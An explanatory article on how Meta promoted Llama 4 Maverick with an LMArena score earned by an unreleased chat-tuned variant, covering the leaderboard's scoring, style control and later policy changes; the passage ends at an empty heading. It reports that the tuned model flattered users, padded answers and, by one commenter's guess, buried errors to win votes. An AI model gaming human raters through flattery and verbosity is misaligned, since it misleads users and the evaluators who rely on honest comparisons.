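# The Llama 4 Maverick leaderboard controversy of April 2025

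## What Meta submitted, what it released and how the difference came out

In April 2025, Meta promoted its new language model, Llama 4 Maverick, with a score of 1417 on LMArena, a website that ranks chatbots by users' votes. That was the second-highest score, but it belonged to a version that Meta had tuned for conversation and did not release. When LMArena put the downloadable version through the same voting, it ranked 32nd.

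### How LMArena turns votes into scores

LMArena, now called Arena, began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, an open project of researchers from UC Berkeley and a group called LMSYS. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* (2025), a post marking the site's second birthday, reports more than three million votes and more than 400 public models. A high rank on its leaderboard is valuable to AI companies, which often cite their rank when they launch new models.

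*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes how the site compares models. A visitor types in any question, and the site picks two models and shows their answers side by side with the names hidden. The visitor votes for the better answer, chooses "tie" or "both are bad", or keeps chatting until one model seems better. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Each comparison is called a battle.

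Hiding the models' names keeps people from voting for a brand, but other things can still sway a vote. There is no answer key, so a vote records which answer the visitor preferred, whether or not they checked the facts. Chiang and colleagues found good agreement between the crowd's votes and those of expert raters, so the votes contain real information about quality, and presumably about taste as well.

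Ranking models by the percentage of battles they win would be misleading, because they don't all face the same opponents. The site deliberately pairs models of similar strength more often, since those pairs need the most votes to separate. A strong model therefore often faces other strong models, which lowers its win percentage.

LMArena gets around this with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It gives every chatbot a single number for its strength, and it assumes that the chance of one beating another depends only on the difference between their two numbers. In the form that Chiang and colleagues use, a chatbot of strength ξ beats a chatbot of strength ξ′ with probability

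1 / (1 + e^(ξ′ − ξ))

A computer then looks for the set of strengths that would make the recorded votes most likely. This works even if two chatbots were never compared directly, as long as they have opponents in common.

The strengths come out as small, unmemorable numbers, so the site stretches them onto the scale that chess players know from Elo ratings. (This is why Meta wrote of an "ELO" of 1417, although LMArena had already swapped the Elo method for Bradley-Terry.) The stretched number is the Arena score. If two models' scores differ by d points, the higher-rated one should win this share of their battles, leaving ties aside:

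expected share of wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

It is the same equation in different units, with one unit of ξ worth about 174 points. For a gap of 150 points, 150 divided by 400 is 0.375, and 10 to the power of −0.375 is about 0.42. The model that is ahead should therefore win about 1/1.42, or roughly 70%, of its battles.

| Gap in Arena score | Expected share of wins for the higher-rated model |
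|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 20 | 53% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 150 | 70% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

LMArena scores are meaningful only relative to each other. Adding 500 points to every model's score would not change any predicted win rate, so whether a score of 1417 is impressive depends entirely on the other models' scores.

The site also lets developers test unreleased models. Under the policy that LMSYS (2024) published, such a model competes under an anonymous label and the developer receives the result privately. LMArena had run more than 300 of these pre-release tests by its second anniversary. *Llama 4 smells bad*, a caustic FastML blog post about the launch, says that private testing was standard practice by then and that Meta had used it for Llama 4 too.

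### The launch of 5 April 2025

Meta released two Llama 4 models for download on a Saturday, Scout and the larger Maverick. It also previewed Behemoth, a much larger model that was still in training. Scout and Maverick were "open-weight" models, meaning that Meta published the numbers that make up each model so that other people could run it on their own machines. This was the whole appeal for the developers and companies Meta was courting.

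Public Maverick, the version whose weights Meta released, has the full name Llama-4-Maverick-17B-128E-Instruct. It has 400 billion parameters, mostly split among 128 "experts" (the "128E" in the name), and uses only about 17 billion of them (the "17B") for any given piece of text. Experimental Maverick appeared on LMArena as Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental. The "03-26" looks like a date, 26 March, which would be ten days before the launch.

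In one sentence near the top of its launch post, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), Meta praised Maverick's ratio of performance to cost, "with an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, used the same words in a launch message that the software developer Simon Willison reproduced on a blog. Only Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked higher on the leaderboard. Meta also published a chart that plotted models' scores against their prices, with Llama on top. According to FastML, the chart left out Gemini 2.5, which was about 20 points ahead. By the rating formula, a lead of that size means about 53 wins in 100, so the experimental Maverick was nearly level with the best model on the site.

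Meta did disclose that the score came from something other than the plain model. Its launch post used the words "experimental chat version" in the same sentence as the score. The chart had a note in small print, and Techweez (2025) quotes Meta's description of the tested version as "optimized for conversationality". On LMArena, the second-placed model had the word "experimental" in its name, as Buchmann (2025) pointed out. But this was a weak clue, because FastML estimated that about half the models on the leaderboard had a label like "experimental" or "preview", and people had mostly stopped paying attention to it.

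More importantly, the launch post did not mention that nobody could download the experimental version, explain what Meta had changed in it, or give an LMArena score for the version that people could download. Two bullet points later, it invited readers to download "Llama 4 Maverick" that same day. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* also complained that nothing warned readers that the result did not apply to the free model.

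The post describes in some detail how Meta trained Maverick after the initial stage of learning from text and images. Engineers first trained the model on a small set of good answers, then rewarded it for solving hard problems, and finally made light corrections using pairs of better and worse answers. Meta wrote that the hardest part was balancing reasoning, conversation and the handling of images. A company might get two quite different chatbots from nearly the same model by striking that balance differently. But the post covers only Maverick in general, not how the chat version differed from it.

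At least some readers missed the distinction. Beebom's *Meta Releases Llama 4 AI Models* attributed the 1417 score to Llama 4 Maverick itself. Later that week, the outlet's *Meta Under Fire for Manipulating Llama 4 Benchmark* acknowledged that Meta had mentioned an experimental chat version, but objected that the company "didn't explain anything further". The main argument over the following weeks was about whether this misled people and whether LMArena's rules allowed it.

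### How users noticed

People who talked to both models noticed that Maverick wrote long, chatty answers with a lot of emojis on LMArena, but not on the services that hosted the downloadable weights. By Monday 7 April, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert had written in Interconnects' *Llama 4* (2025) that "many, many people" had remarked on the difference, and that it persisted even when they used the system prompt (the standing instructions for a chatbot) that Meta recommended. Lambert went back to the launch post, found the phrase about an experimental chat version and concluded that the LMArena version was a different model.

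Lambert also preferred dealing with the public version, which he found "quite smart" and reasonable in tone, while the LMArena version struck him as juvenile. Some early test results support his view that the public version was smart. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Maverick 49 points on an index of seven standard tests, just under GPT-4o's 50 and ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Maverick did badly on a test of understanding long stories, scoring 28.1% against 90.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro at the greatest length on which both were tested.

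The situation was harder to understand at the time because hosting companies had had no time to prepare for the weekend release. Al-Dahle blamed this for the uneven quality people were seeing and predicted that it would take several days for everyone to get their setups right. That may well explain the differences between hosting companies, but it can't explain the difference between LMArena and the rest, since LMArena was running another model. Al-Dahle also flatly denied a separate rumour that Meta had trained Llama 4 on the questions of standard tests. The two accusations were often made together that week, but the LMArena affair doesn't depend on whether the rumour was true.

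The press began covering the story at the start of the week. Gizmodo's *Meta Cheated on AI Benchmarks* credits Kylie Robison's report in The Verge, and Buchmann credits TechCrunch.

### LMArena's response and the second listing

LMArena responded on X. Techweez dates the statement to two days after the release, which would be 7 April, while Willison (2025) has a copy timestamped 1:26 a.m. on 8 April. Time zones probably explain the difference.

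With the statement, which Willison quotes at length, LMArena publicly released the results of more than 2,000 battles, including the users' questions, the models' answers and the votes. It also announced that it was adding the public version of Maverick to the site. It blamed Meta, saying the company "should have made it clearer" that the experimental model was a custom version built to please human voters. LMArena also promised to change its leaderboard policies, which hinted that the old ones had left some room for this. The Decoder looked through the battles and found the longer answers, heavier formatting and frequent emojis that users had been describing.

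The public version of Maverick then had to collect votes like any other new model. It was on the leaderboard by 11 April. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reproduces a post on X from that day showing it in 32nd place, and The Decoder gave the same rank on 12 April. It was behind GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all months old. In its launch post Meta had claimed that Maverick beat GPT-4o "across a broad range of widely reported benchmarks". According to FastML, it ranked next to Athene and Hunyuan, two models that few people outside the field had heard of, and just above GPT-4o-mini, OpenAI's small budget model.

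### How big was the drop?

The fall from 2nd to 32nd may reflect a large drop in quality, but the ranks alone can't show that, because a model's rank also depends on how close the other models' scores are. If thirty models were within 50 points of each other, a model that slipped from the top of that group to the bottom would lose 29 places, but it would still win about 43 out of 100 battles against the model it used to be level with. Where scores are further apart, the same 50-point drop might lower it by only two places.

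Every LMArena score has a margin of error. In the ranking method that Chiang and colleagues describe, a model's rank is one plus the number of models that have higher scores and whose margins don't overlap with its own. More votes shrink the margins, so a model can gain or lose places even if nobody's opinion of it has changed. When The Decoder reported the 32nd place, it warned that the differences in score between models were "often marginal".

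The gap in Arena score is a better measure than rank because it translates directly into battles won and lost. Reports of the second listing led with the rank, but Arena has since published the full, dated history of its leaderboards, including the scores. A fair comparison takes both versions' scores from the same board in April 2025. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that the site tightened its filtering of repetitive questions in July 2025, changed how it weights battles, and has kept adjusting its method since, so a later score for public Maverick isn't comparable with the 1417.

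Hypothetical scores for public Maverick show how much a gap between the two models would matter. If public Maverick had 1317 points, experimental Maverick would be expected to win 64% of battles between them. The figure would be 70% if public Maverick had 1267 points and 76% if it had 1217. Even at the largest of these gaps, public Maverick would still win about one battle in four.

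## Whether Meta misled readers and whether the rules allowed it

Everyone involved agreed that the experimental and public versions of Maverick were different models. They disagreed about whether Meta had made this clear and whether the experimental version belonged on LMArena's public leaderboard. These are separate questions, because a company can follow a leaderboard's rules and still mislead its customers.

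### Meta's defence

Meta first responded in an email from a spokesperson, Ashley Gabriel, quoted in The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025). "We experiment with all types of custom variants," Gabriel wrote, describing the experimental Maverick as a chat-optimized variant that "also performs well on LMArena". Gabriel added that Meta had now released its open version and looked forward to seeing how developers would customize it.

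This argument is reasonable in part. People who download open weights often train them further, so they may well want to know how good a model can get with more training. A score for a chat-tuned Maverick helps answer that. Meta also disclosed the tuning, though only briefly, in the launch post and in the model's name on LMArena.

Developers had neither the tuned weights nor a description of the tuning, so they couldn't repeat it. The 1417 score measured only how well Maverick could perform when Meta's own engineers tuned it.

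Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, spoke more bluntly in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Mark Zuckerberg*, 29 April 2025). Patel pointed out that Maverick was number 35 on the leaderboard. Zuckerberg replied that Meta's team had found it "relatively easy" to tune a version that could be "way at the top", and that the released model ranked lower because it had "no tuning for that at all". He also said that many benchmarks were easy to game, and that LMArena in particular was often skewed toward things that normal people don't do with a chatbot. Optimizing too hard for such tests had "led us astray", he said, because it hadn't produced the version of Meta's assistant, Meta AI, that people liked best.

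This is a good defence of the released model but a poor one of the launch post. If Zuckerberg is right, customers are better off without the tuning, and Lambert, who found the LMArena version juvenile, would probably agree. But Meta put the score near the top of its announcement. If a top score is easy to get and has little to do with quality, Meta should have told readers that on 5 April.

The word "also" in Gabriel's email makes the high score sound like a side effect of tuning for chat, whereas Zuckerberg described a version tuned to reach the top of the leaderboard. He was speaking off the cuff, so his exact words may not mean much, but Meta has given two rather different impressions of what the experimental model was for.

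### What the critics and LMArena objected to

Critics argued that a score used to advertise a product should come from that product. A carmaker would face the same complaint if it advertised the fuel economy of a specially built prototype, even if the advertisement called it a prototype. Willison told The Verge that the second place had been really impressive, and admitted to "kicking myself for not reading the small print". Willison now considered the score "completely worthless to me" because the model that earned it wasn't available to use. The Verge added that developers use benchmarks to choose which model to build on, so a score for an unavailable model can lead them to the wrong choice.

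Meta's best defence is that it labelled the model "experimental", but on LMArena that word didn't tell readers that a model was unavailable. The model in first place was called Gemini-2.5-Pro-Exp-03-25, where "Exp" meant experimental. Willison's *25 posts tagged “chatbot-arena”* (2025) includes a note from 4 April, the day before Meta's launch, that Google was still offering this model for free under that name. The top two models on the board therefore had nearly identical labels, but people could use only Google's. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that many users assumed the experimental Maverick was the public release, even though Meta had openly labelled it.

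LMArena took a middle position. In the statement quoted by Willison (2025), it faulted Meta's disclosure but did not accuse Meta of breaking a rule. It wrote only that Meta's interpretation of the policy "did not match what we expect from model providers", which implies that the policy was open to more than one interpretation.

The critics have the better case on disclosure. Meta's sentence was accurate, but it didn't say that the tested version differed from the released one. That was the most important fact for anyone thinking of using Maverick, and including it would have taken about five more words. Willison writes about new models constantly and still missed the distinction. It's harder to say whether Meta meant to mislead. It wrote "experimental chat version" next to the score, which a company trying to hide the substitution completely would be unlikely to do. But companies also use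 small print because they know that most people won't read it, and Meta's public statements don't show whether it was doing that here.

### Three accusations that people ran together

The complaint about LMArena soon got mixed up with two others, and the evidence for each is very different.

Meta admitted that it had put a different version on LMArena but denied training Llama 4 on test sets, the fixed lists of questions that make up most benchmarks. A model trained on those questions can do well by remembering the answers. Neowin's *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations* reproduces the anonymous post behind this rumour. The post's writer claimed that Meta's leadership had suggested getting results that would look "okay" by mixing test sets into post-training, the stage in which engineers turn a raw model into a usable assistant. The writer also claimed to have offered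 to resign over it.

The post is weak evidence. Its writer was anonymous and also repeated hearsay about an executive's resignation. The writer claimed only that the leadership suggested the practice, which isn't quite the same as doing it. Ahmad Al-Dahle, a Meta executive, said the claim was "simply not true and we would never do that", but he had an obvious interest in denying it, so his denial doesn't prove much either.

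Training on test sets probably doesn't explain the score of 1417 on LMArena. LMSYS said it ran the site partly because it received a constant supply of new questions, which models can't have memorized. Memorizing the answers to a maths test also wouldn't do much to make a model popular with people asking for jokes or travel advice.

The remaining accusation is that Meta used different models for different benchmarks, picking whichever did best on each. Yann LeCun made it in an interview with the Financial Times in January 2026, while he was leaving Meta to start a company. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* quotes him as saying that "results were fudged a little bit", but it paraphrases the part about different models for different benchmarks.

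LeCun was not in charge of Llama 4, which makes him a less ideal witness than he seems. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) gives his former post as chief AI scientist of Meta's Fundamental AI Research team (FAIR), while Llama 4 came from a separate generative AI organization under Al-Dahle. According to The Decoder, LeCun claimed to have had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models since the first Llama. He was also on bad terms with the company's new AI leadership and considers language models a dead end on the way to superintelligence. That gave him some motive to be harsh, although someone leaving a company can also speak more frankly.

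LeCun's remark is probably most reliable on what he would have seen himself as a senior scientist. He said Zuckerberg was "really upset", lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the whole generative AI organization. If this is right, Meta's leadership took the matter far more seriously in private than Zuckerberg's relaxed answer to Patel suggested.

LeCun's remark adds little to what was already known about the benchmarks. Meta's launch post shows that at least one result, the LMArena score, came from a special version. The quoted words don't identify a test or a model, so LeCun may have meant only that result, or he may have meant that Meta also swapped models for its maths, coding or image tests. Anyone can check by running those tests on the public version of Maverick and comparing the results with Meta's. A small shortfall could come from differences in setup, but a large one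 on several tests would support the broader reading.

### What LMArena's policy allowed

LMSYS first published its policy in March 2024 and updated it on 31 May 2024. The policy restricted the public leaderboard to models that outsiders could access by downloading the weights, using a public API (a connection that lets programs send questions to a model) or using a public service such as a chatbot website.

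The experimental version of Maverick does not meet the open-weights criterion, because Meta published the weights of a different version. It probably does not meet the API criterion either. The hosting companies that offered Maverick were running the downloadable weights, and there is no sign that Meta sold access to the experimental version.

The remaining condition is availability through a public service, and here there is a little more doubt, because Meta runs one, Meta AI. If Meta had made experimental Maverick available to the public there, the model would have qualified, even though nobody could download it. But Gabriel didn't claim this in the email to The Verge, although it would have been an excellent defence. Gabriel called the model a version that Meta had "experimented with". On the public evidence, then, experimental Maverick met none of the three conditions.

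Under the policy, LMArena would test such models only privately and then remove them from the site. The experimental version of Maverick instead received a public score under the Llama name.

This helps explain why some reports said that Meta had broken no rules. The Verge wrote that Meta's conduct "isn't explicitly against LMArena's rules", and heise online wrote that nothing specifically prohibited testing customized versions. Both were right about the submission, since LMArena's policy invited companies to test unreleased models. The policy barred LMArena from publishing scores for those models, but it did not require developers to report how a tested model differed from the released one or limit what they could say in a launch post.

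LMArena itself departed most clearly from the written policy, and its statement didn't explain how that happened. It may have listed the experimental model knowing that nobody could get it. Or it may have treated the release of "Llama 4 Maverick" as the release of the model it had been testing. That would have been an easy mistake, because the policy required LMArena to switch a model "immediately" to the process for public models if the company released it during a test, and the procedure didn't include a check that the tested and released models were the same. LMArena's complaint about Meta's "interpretation of our policy" fits the second explanation better. Even so, LMArena could have caught the problem by looking for somewhere to download or use a model called Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental.

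LMArena seems to have corrected the listing fairly quickly, presumably by removing experimental Maverick. A copy of the top five that Willison posted on 17 April has Gemini 2.5 Pro at 1439 and the next model at 1407. Experimental Maverick should have been between them but is missing.

LMArena may, however, have had a newer policy by April 2025. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a long critique of the site by researchers at the AI company Cohere and several universities, mentions a policy document from December 2024. The parts the paper describes cover how often models appear in battles, when LMArena retires them and how it shares data. This document probably kept the limit on which models could be listed, because the limit is in both the May 2024 text and the one from mid-2025.

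At the end of April 2025, LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* said it had "always been our policy" to publish results only for publicly available models. This describes the policy correctly. A post on X that day, quoted in Willison (2025), *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, went further: "We only publish the score for the model they release publicly." That is a claim about LMArena's practice, and experimental Maverick had been a counterexample three weeks earlier.

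Singh and colleagues wrote that there was "no guarantee" that a listed model matched the public one. Their evidence was LMArena's statement about Llama 4 and The Verge's report. This one case is enough to show that LMArena couldn't guarantee a match, but it doesn't show that the problem went further.

### How the rules changed

LMArena said in its April statement that it was updating its policies, but it didn't give the new wording. The next version that includes dates is LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, which refers to changes taking effect in June and July 2025. It's unclear which of its differences from the 2024 text were made in April. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated 30 April 2026, addresses the Maverick problem much more directly.

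| Version of the policy | Ways onto the public leaderboard | Must the tested and released models match? |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Open weights, public API or public service | No explicit rule |
| Mid-2025 | The same three, with stricter definitions | No explicit rule for a company's own models |
| April 2026 | The same three, or an early release on LMArena | Yes for early releases, with written confirmation |

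The mid-2025 version mostly tightened definitions. Models now had to be "generally available to the public", while the older text had required only that third parties could access them. An API needed transparent pricing and documentation, and a service had to be "widely accessible". These changes would have made it harder to argue that an obscure form of access counted as a release.

LMArena also introduced a rule that "third-party endpoints" must stay the same for as long as they are listed. These are services that a company builds on top of models, including other companies' models. The rule wouldn't have applied to Maverick, because Meta was submitting its own model.

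The 2026 policy has a fourth way onto the leaderboard, for companies that want a score on launch day before the model is available anywhere else. The company must let people chat with the model directly on LMArena, promise publicly that the model will be generally available within two weeks of the score, and confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it intends to release. If the two turn out to differ, Arena removes the model until it can be evaluated again under the policy.

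Experimental Maverick would have needed this route, since it didn't qualify under the other three. The two-week deadline alone might not have excluded it, because Meta did release a model called Llama 4 Maverick the same day it advertised the score. But the requirement that the models be identical would have forced Meta to give up the listing or sign a false statement, which would have been much harder to defend than a vague label. LMArena would also have had a written rule for taking the score down, without having to appeal to what it "expected" of developers.

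How well this works depends on whether LMArena can detect a false confirmation from a developer, and the policy doesn't specify a method. For an open-weight model, LMArena could fairly easily run the published weights and compare their answers with those of the tested model. A closed model runs on the company's own servers, so LMArena sees only its answers. Chatbots often answer the same question differently each time, so a few mismatched answers wouldn't prove anything, and a company could also change the model later without changing its name. Users noticed the difference between the two versions of Maverick because only one filled its answers with emojis. A subtler difference, such as a slightly more agreeable tone, would have been much harder to notice.

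The April 2026 text has another gap, because it lets a developer choose the system prompt when LMArena tests a public model. Two copies of a model with identical weights can sound quite different if one is told to be warm and chatty. An undated and apparently later version, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, leaves out the sentence about system prompts but doesn't prohibit them. It also limits the leaderboard to "first-party foundation models" that are available worldwide.

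None of these versions restricts what a company puts in its own advertising. Under the 2026 rules, a developer can still quote an early score on launch day if it has signed the confirmation. LMArena can take the score down if the confirmation proves false, but by then most of the launch coverage will already have repeated the score.

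## What the tuned model did to win votes

LMArena released more than 2,000 battles in a viewer on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, where anyone could read what experimental Maverick had written and see how people voted on it. LMArena had done the same in July 2024 for GPT-4o-mini, another model whose high rank puzzled people.

LMArena didn't explain in its statement how it chose the battles, and the name of the data file begins with "clean", which suggests some filtering, so a win rate calculated from these battles could be misleading. The battles are better evidence of how the model wrote, since its habits show up in nearly every answer.

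### What readers found in the battles

A commenter on thezvi, the newsletter of the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz, said the tuned model began almost every answer with praise such as "That's a very insightful question!" Its replies to simple questions often ran past 1,000 words, with emojis, pointless numbered lists and a tiresome "wacky" persona, and sometimes took 500 words to reach the actual answer. The commenter guessed that this helped the model hide its mistakes, because people are more likely to miss a wrong sum in a long answer than in the first line. That's plausible, but the comment gives no count to support it.

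FastML highlighted an answer in which experimental Maverick used family reunions to explain queries, keys and values, the sets of numbers a chatbot uses to work out which earlier words matter for the next one. A beginner might well prefer that to algebra, so the analogy alone doesn't make the answer bad. FastML's more serious complaint was that the model made things up.

In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) measured how the two Mavericks differed. They gave public Maverick the prompts from the released battles and paired its answers with the experimental version's. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then judged which answer in each pair showed more of a given trait. The score for each trait is the share of pairs in which experimental Maverick showed more of it, minus the share in which public Maverick did. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no overall difference.

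| Trait | Experimental compared with public Maverick |
|---|---|
| Wordier | 0.97 |
| More bold and italic text | 0.96 |
| More enthusiastic | 0.95 |
| Engages more actively with the user | 0.95 |
| More personal pronouns | 0.94 |
| Follows the requested format more strictly | −0.14 |
| More formal | −0.37 |

A score of 0.97 means that the experimental version was wordier in at least 97% of the pairs. Wordiness is easy to judge, and on a sample of other battles Gemini's labels for it matched human labels 95% of the time, though an AI judge can still be wrong. Experimental Maverick was also somewhat worse at keeping to a format the user asked for, which seems to be a side effect of the tuning.

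These scores describe how the model differed from the publicly released version, but not which differences won votes. LMArena had a statistical tool for working that out.

### How style control works

LMArena built style control because of cases like GPT-4o-mini, which outranked some much larger models. LMSYS published the method on 28 August 2024 in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang.

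The ordinary Bradley-Terry model predicts a battle from the two chatbots' strengths alone. Style control adds a term for the difference in style between the two answers:

chance that the first chatbot wins = 1 / (1 + e^(ξ′ − ξ − γz))

As before, ξ and ξ′ are the strengths of the first and second chatbots. Here z is how much longer the first answer is, and γ is the weight voters give to length. The full version has a separate z and γ for each of four features: length, headers, bold text and lists.

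LMArena starts by measuring the features in every battle. For length, it divides the difference between the two answers' token counts by their sum (a token is a word or piece of a word). Answers of 520 and 500 tokens get 20/1020, or about 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens get 20/60, or about 0.33. The gap is 20 tokens both times, but a reader would notice only the second. LMArena also rescales the features so that their weights are comparable.

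It then estimates the weights and the strengths together from the votes. It can separate the effect of length from strength because each chatbot's answers vary in length. If chatbots tend to win more often when their answers are longer than usual for them, the weight on length goes up.

Finally, LMArena ranks the chatbots by their new strengths and ignores the style terms. The ranking therefore estimates which chatbot would win if both answers had the same length and formatting.

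Suppose a wordy chatbot wins 60% of its battles against a terse one. Its odds of winning are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and its total advantage is the natural logarithm of 1.5, about 0.405. Suppose also that its answers are one unit longer on the rescaled measure and that length has a weight of 0.238, the value LMArena found in April 2025. Length then accounts for 0.238 of the advantage, and strength accounts for the remaining 0.167. If both chatbots gave equally long answers, the wordy one would be expected to win about 54% of the time.

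When Li and colleagues first applied the method, GPT-4o-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Length had a far larger effect than any kind of formatting.

Experimental Maverick also fell, but only from 2nd place to 5th, with 1307 points, when The Decoder switched on style control in the week of the launch. The 110-point drop doesn't measure the effect of style alone, because style control recalculates every model's score. Experimental Maverick still ranked far above public Maverick, which placed 32nd. Ranks are a crude guide, but length and formatting seem to explain only part of the gap between the two versions. The rest could come from better answers, or from a kind of charm that the four features don't capture.

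In April 2025, readers had to turn on style control themselves. It had become the default by 26 August, when Arena announced that its search leaderboard would be an exception and go back to "ordinary Bradley-Terry". Other companies have also adopted style control. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) includes it in the method for a rival leaderboard.

### Tone and emojis

Two weeks after the Maverick controversy, LMArena tested whether cheerfulness also wins votes. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues added the number of emojis and each answer's tone to the style features. They used Gemini 2.0 Flash to sort the answers into five tones, from "very negative" (such as angry or sarcastic) to "very positive" (extremely enthusiastic and very cheerful). They also repeated the analysis without length and formatting.

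| Feature | Weight with all features | Weight with only emojis and tone |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.238 | – |
| Headers | 0.029 | – |
| Lists | 0.020 | – |
| Bold text | 0.014 | – |
| Emoji count | −0.004 | −0.005 |
| Very positive tone | 0.029 | 0.042 |
| Positive tone | 0.015 | 0.026 |
| Neutral tone | −0.026 | −0.046 |
| Negative tone | −0.043 | −0.052 |
| Very negative tone | −0.003 | 0.001 |

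Length has by far the largest weight, about eight times that of headers or a very positive tone. One extra unit of length would raise the chance of winning an even battle from 50% to 56%, which is worth about 41 points of Arena score.

Emojis, the feature people mocked most, had almost no measured effect of their own on votes. If anything, the effect was slightly negative. A version that wrote the same long, warm answers without emojis might therefore have done just as well.

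However, an answer full of emojis is likely to count as "very positive", so the tone weights may absorb some of the emojis' effect. Dropping the formatting features doesn't settle this, because tone was still in the analysis. A run with emojis alone would show their effect without adjusting for tone.

Chen and colleagues also counted wins by tone. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. But very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time. Chen and colleagues suggest this comes from requests like "Roast me", where the user doesn't want a polite answer.

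The 64% figure is a plain count of wins that doesn't adjust for length or for which models wrote the answers. Newer models seemed to be more expressive than older ones and were presumably also better, so they would have won many of these battles in any tone. The small weights for tone in the main analysis also suggest that much of the 64% has causes other than tone.

With all the controls applied, experimental Maverick and Grok 3 fell in rank, while the more subdued Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose. This fits the suspicion that the way Maverick wrote had raised its score, but the method can err in either direction.

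Style control can overcorrect, because some things that make an answer longer also make it better. Li and colleagues give the example of a reasoning question, where writing out the steps adds length and helps the model get the right result. Style control may then treat part of that improvement as mere style. It can also undercorrect, because it adjusts only for the features it measures. Neither analysis has a feature for jokes or for praise of the user's question, which the commenter had found at the start of nearly every answer by experimental Maverick. If the jokes and praise won votes without changing the measured tone, their effect still counts towards the model's "strength".

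Both analyses are observational, as their authors acknowledge. LMArena could get more convincing evidence from an experiment by writing a long and a short version of one answer with the same content and randomly choosing which one voters see. Li and colleagues said in 2024 that they hoped to run randomized trials of this kind.

### Do the votes measure quality?

LMArena has never treated a reply's style as simply an error to remove. Li and colleagues wrote that, from the point of view of human preference, "it's not just what you say, but how you say it". Many questions people ask a chatbot have no single right answer, and a clear layout or a friendly explanation can make a reply more useful. A leaderboard that ignored style entirely would therefore not be measuring people's preferences.

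A vote records what someone liked in one conversation. A user may enjoy being praised for an insightful question once but find it grating by the fiftieth time. Zuckerberg's remark that tuning for such tests hadn't produced the assistant people liked best points to this problem, which matters even to someone who thinks only preferences count.

Surge AI, which sells human evaluations of AI models, argues that LMArena's voters reward wrong answers because they skim for two seconds and pick whatever looks impressive. When asked "what time is it?", the tuned Maverick produced bulleted options, bold text and emojis without answering. It couldn't tell the time without a clock, but it could have said so in one sentence.

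Surge also shows two LMArena battles in which the worse answer won, though it doesn't link either to Maverick. In one, the winning answer claimed that a round 9-inch baking pan is the same size as a rectangular 9-by-13-inch pan, but the losing answer correctly explained that they hold different amounts. The rectangular pan has an area of 117 square inches, nearly twice the round pan's area of about 64. In the other battle, about *The Wizard of Oz*, the winning answer placed a line of Dorothy's at her first sight of the Emerald City. The losing answer correctly placed it at her arrival in Oz.

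These examples show that confident errors can win votes, but not how often they do. Surge estimates that it disagreed with 52% of 500 votes. If every vote had to go to one answer or the other, random voting would produce about 50% disagreement, so the votes would be worthless. That is hard to reconcile with the good agreement that Chiang and colleagues found between the crowd and expert raters. Allowing ties leaves more room for disagreement, and we can't interpret the figure without knowing how Surge picked the votes and counted ties. Surge also has a commercial reason to prefer paid raters to volunteers.

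Its complaint that LMArena has no quality control is also too strong, because in September 2025 LMArena began removing votes from users with statistically abnormal voting patterns. But this targets people who vote arbitrarily, and it wouldn't catch someone who sincerely preferred the wrong answer about cake pans.

Findeis and colleagues found more moderate results when they applied their trait scores to a larger sample of 10,000 English-language battles from the summer of 2024, comparing winning answers with losing ones. Structured formatting scored 0.17, wordiness 0.16 and factual correctness 0.11. Voters apparently favoured accurate answers, though a little less consistently than long and structured ones.

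The figure for accuracy is the least reliable of the three. Gemini's judgments about which answer was more accurate matched those of human labellers only 64% of the time. Random errors would tend to hide a real preference for accuracy, but if Gemini mistook polished answers for accurate ones, as hurried people may do, the preference would look stronger than it was.

Recruited raters, including experts, also favor long answers. In a separate set of comparisons with such raters, Findeis and colleagues found scores for wordiness of 0.30 to 0.32 among experts and 0.37 among non-experts. Replacing LMArena's volunteers with experts would probably reduce the preference for long answers but not eliminate it.

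Voters' tastes have also been fairly steady. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* found little change in the style weights between April and July 2025, so the publicity about Maverick doesn't seem to have put people off long answers. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied 1.26 million votes from 2023 and 2024 on pairs of unchanged models in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*. The share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.7 percentage points a month, but in 2024 the stronger model in each pair kept winning the same share of the decisive votes. This is good for a ranking built on comparisons because it shows that the votes measure something stable, although a stable preference for long answers would produce the same result.

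According to Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026), Arena has ranked models by the factual accuracy of their answers as well as by human preference since 14 July 2026. A charming answer that gets the cake pan wrong can still win a voter's preference, but the mistake should count against the model in the accuracy ranking.

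## How much private testing could have raised the score

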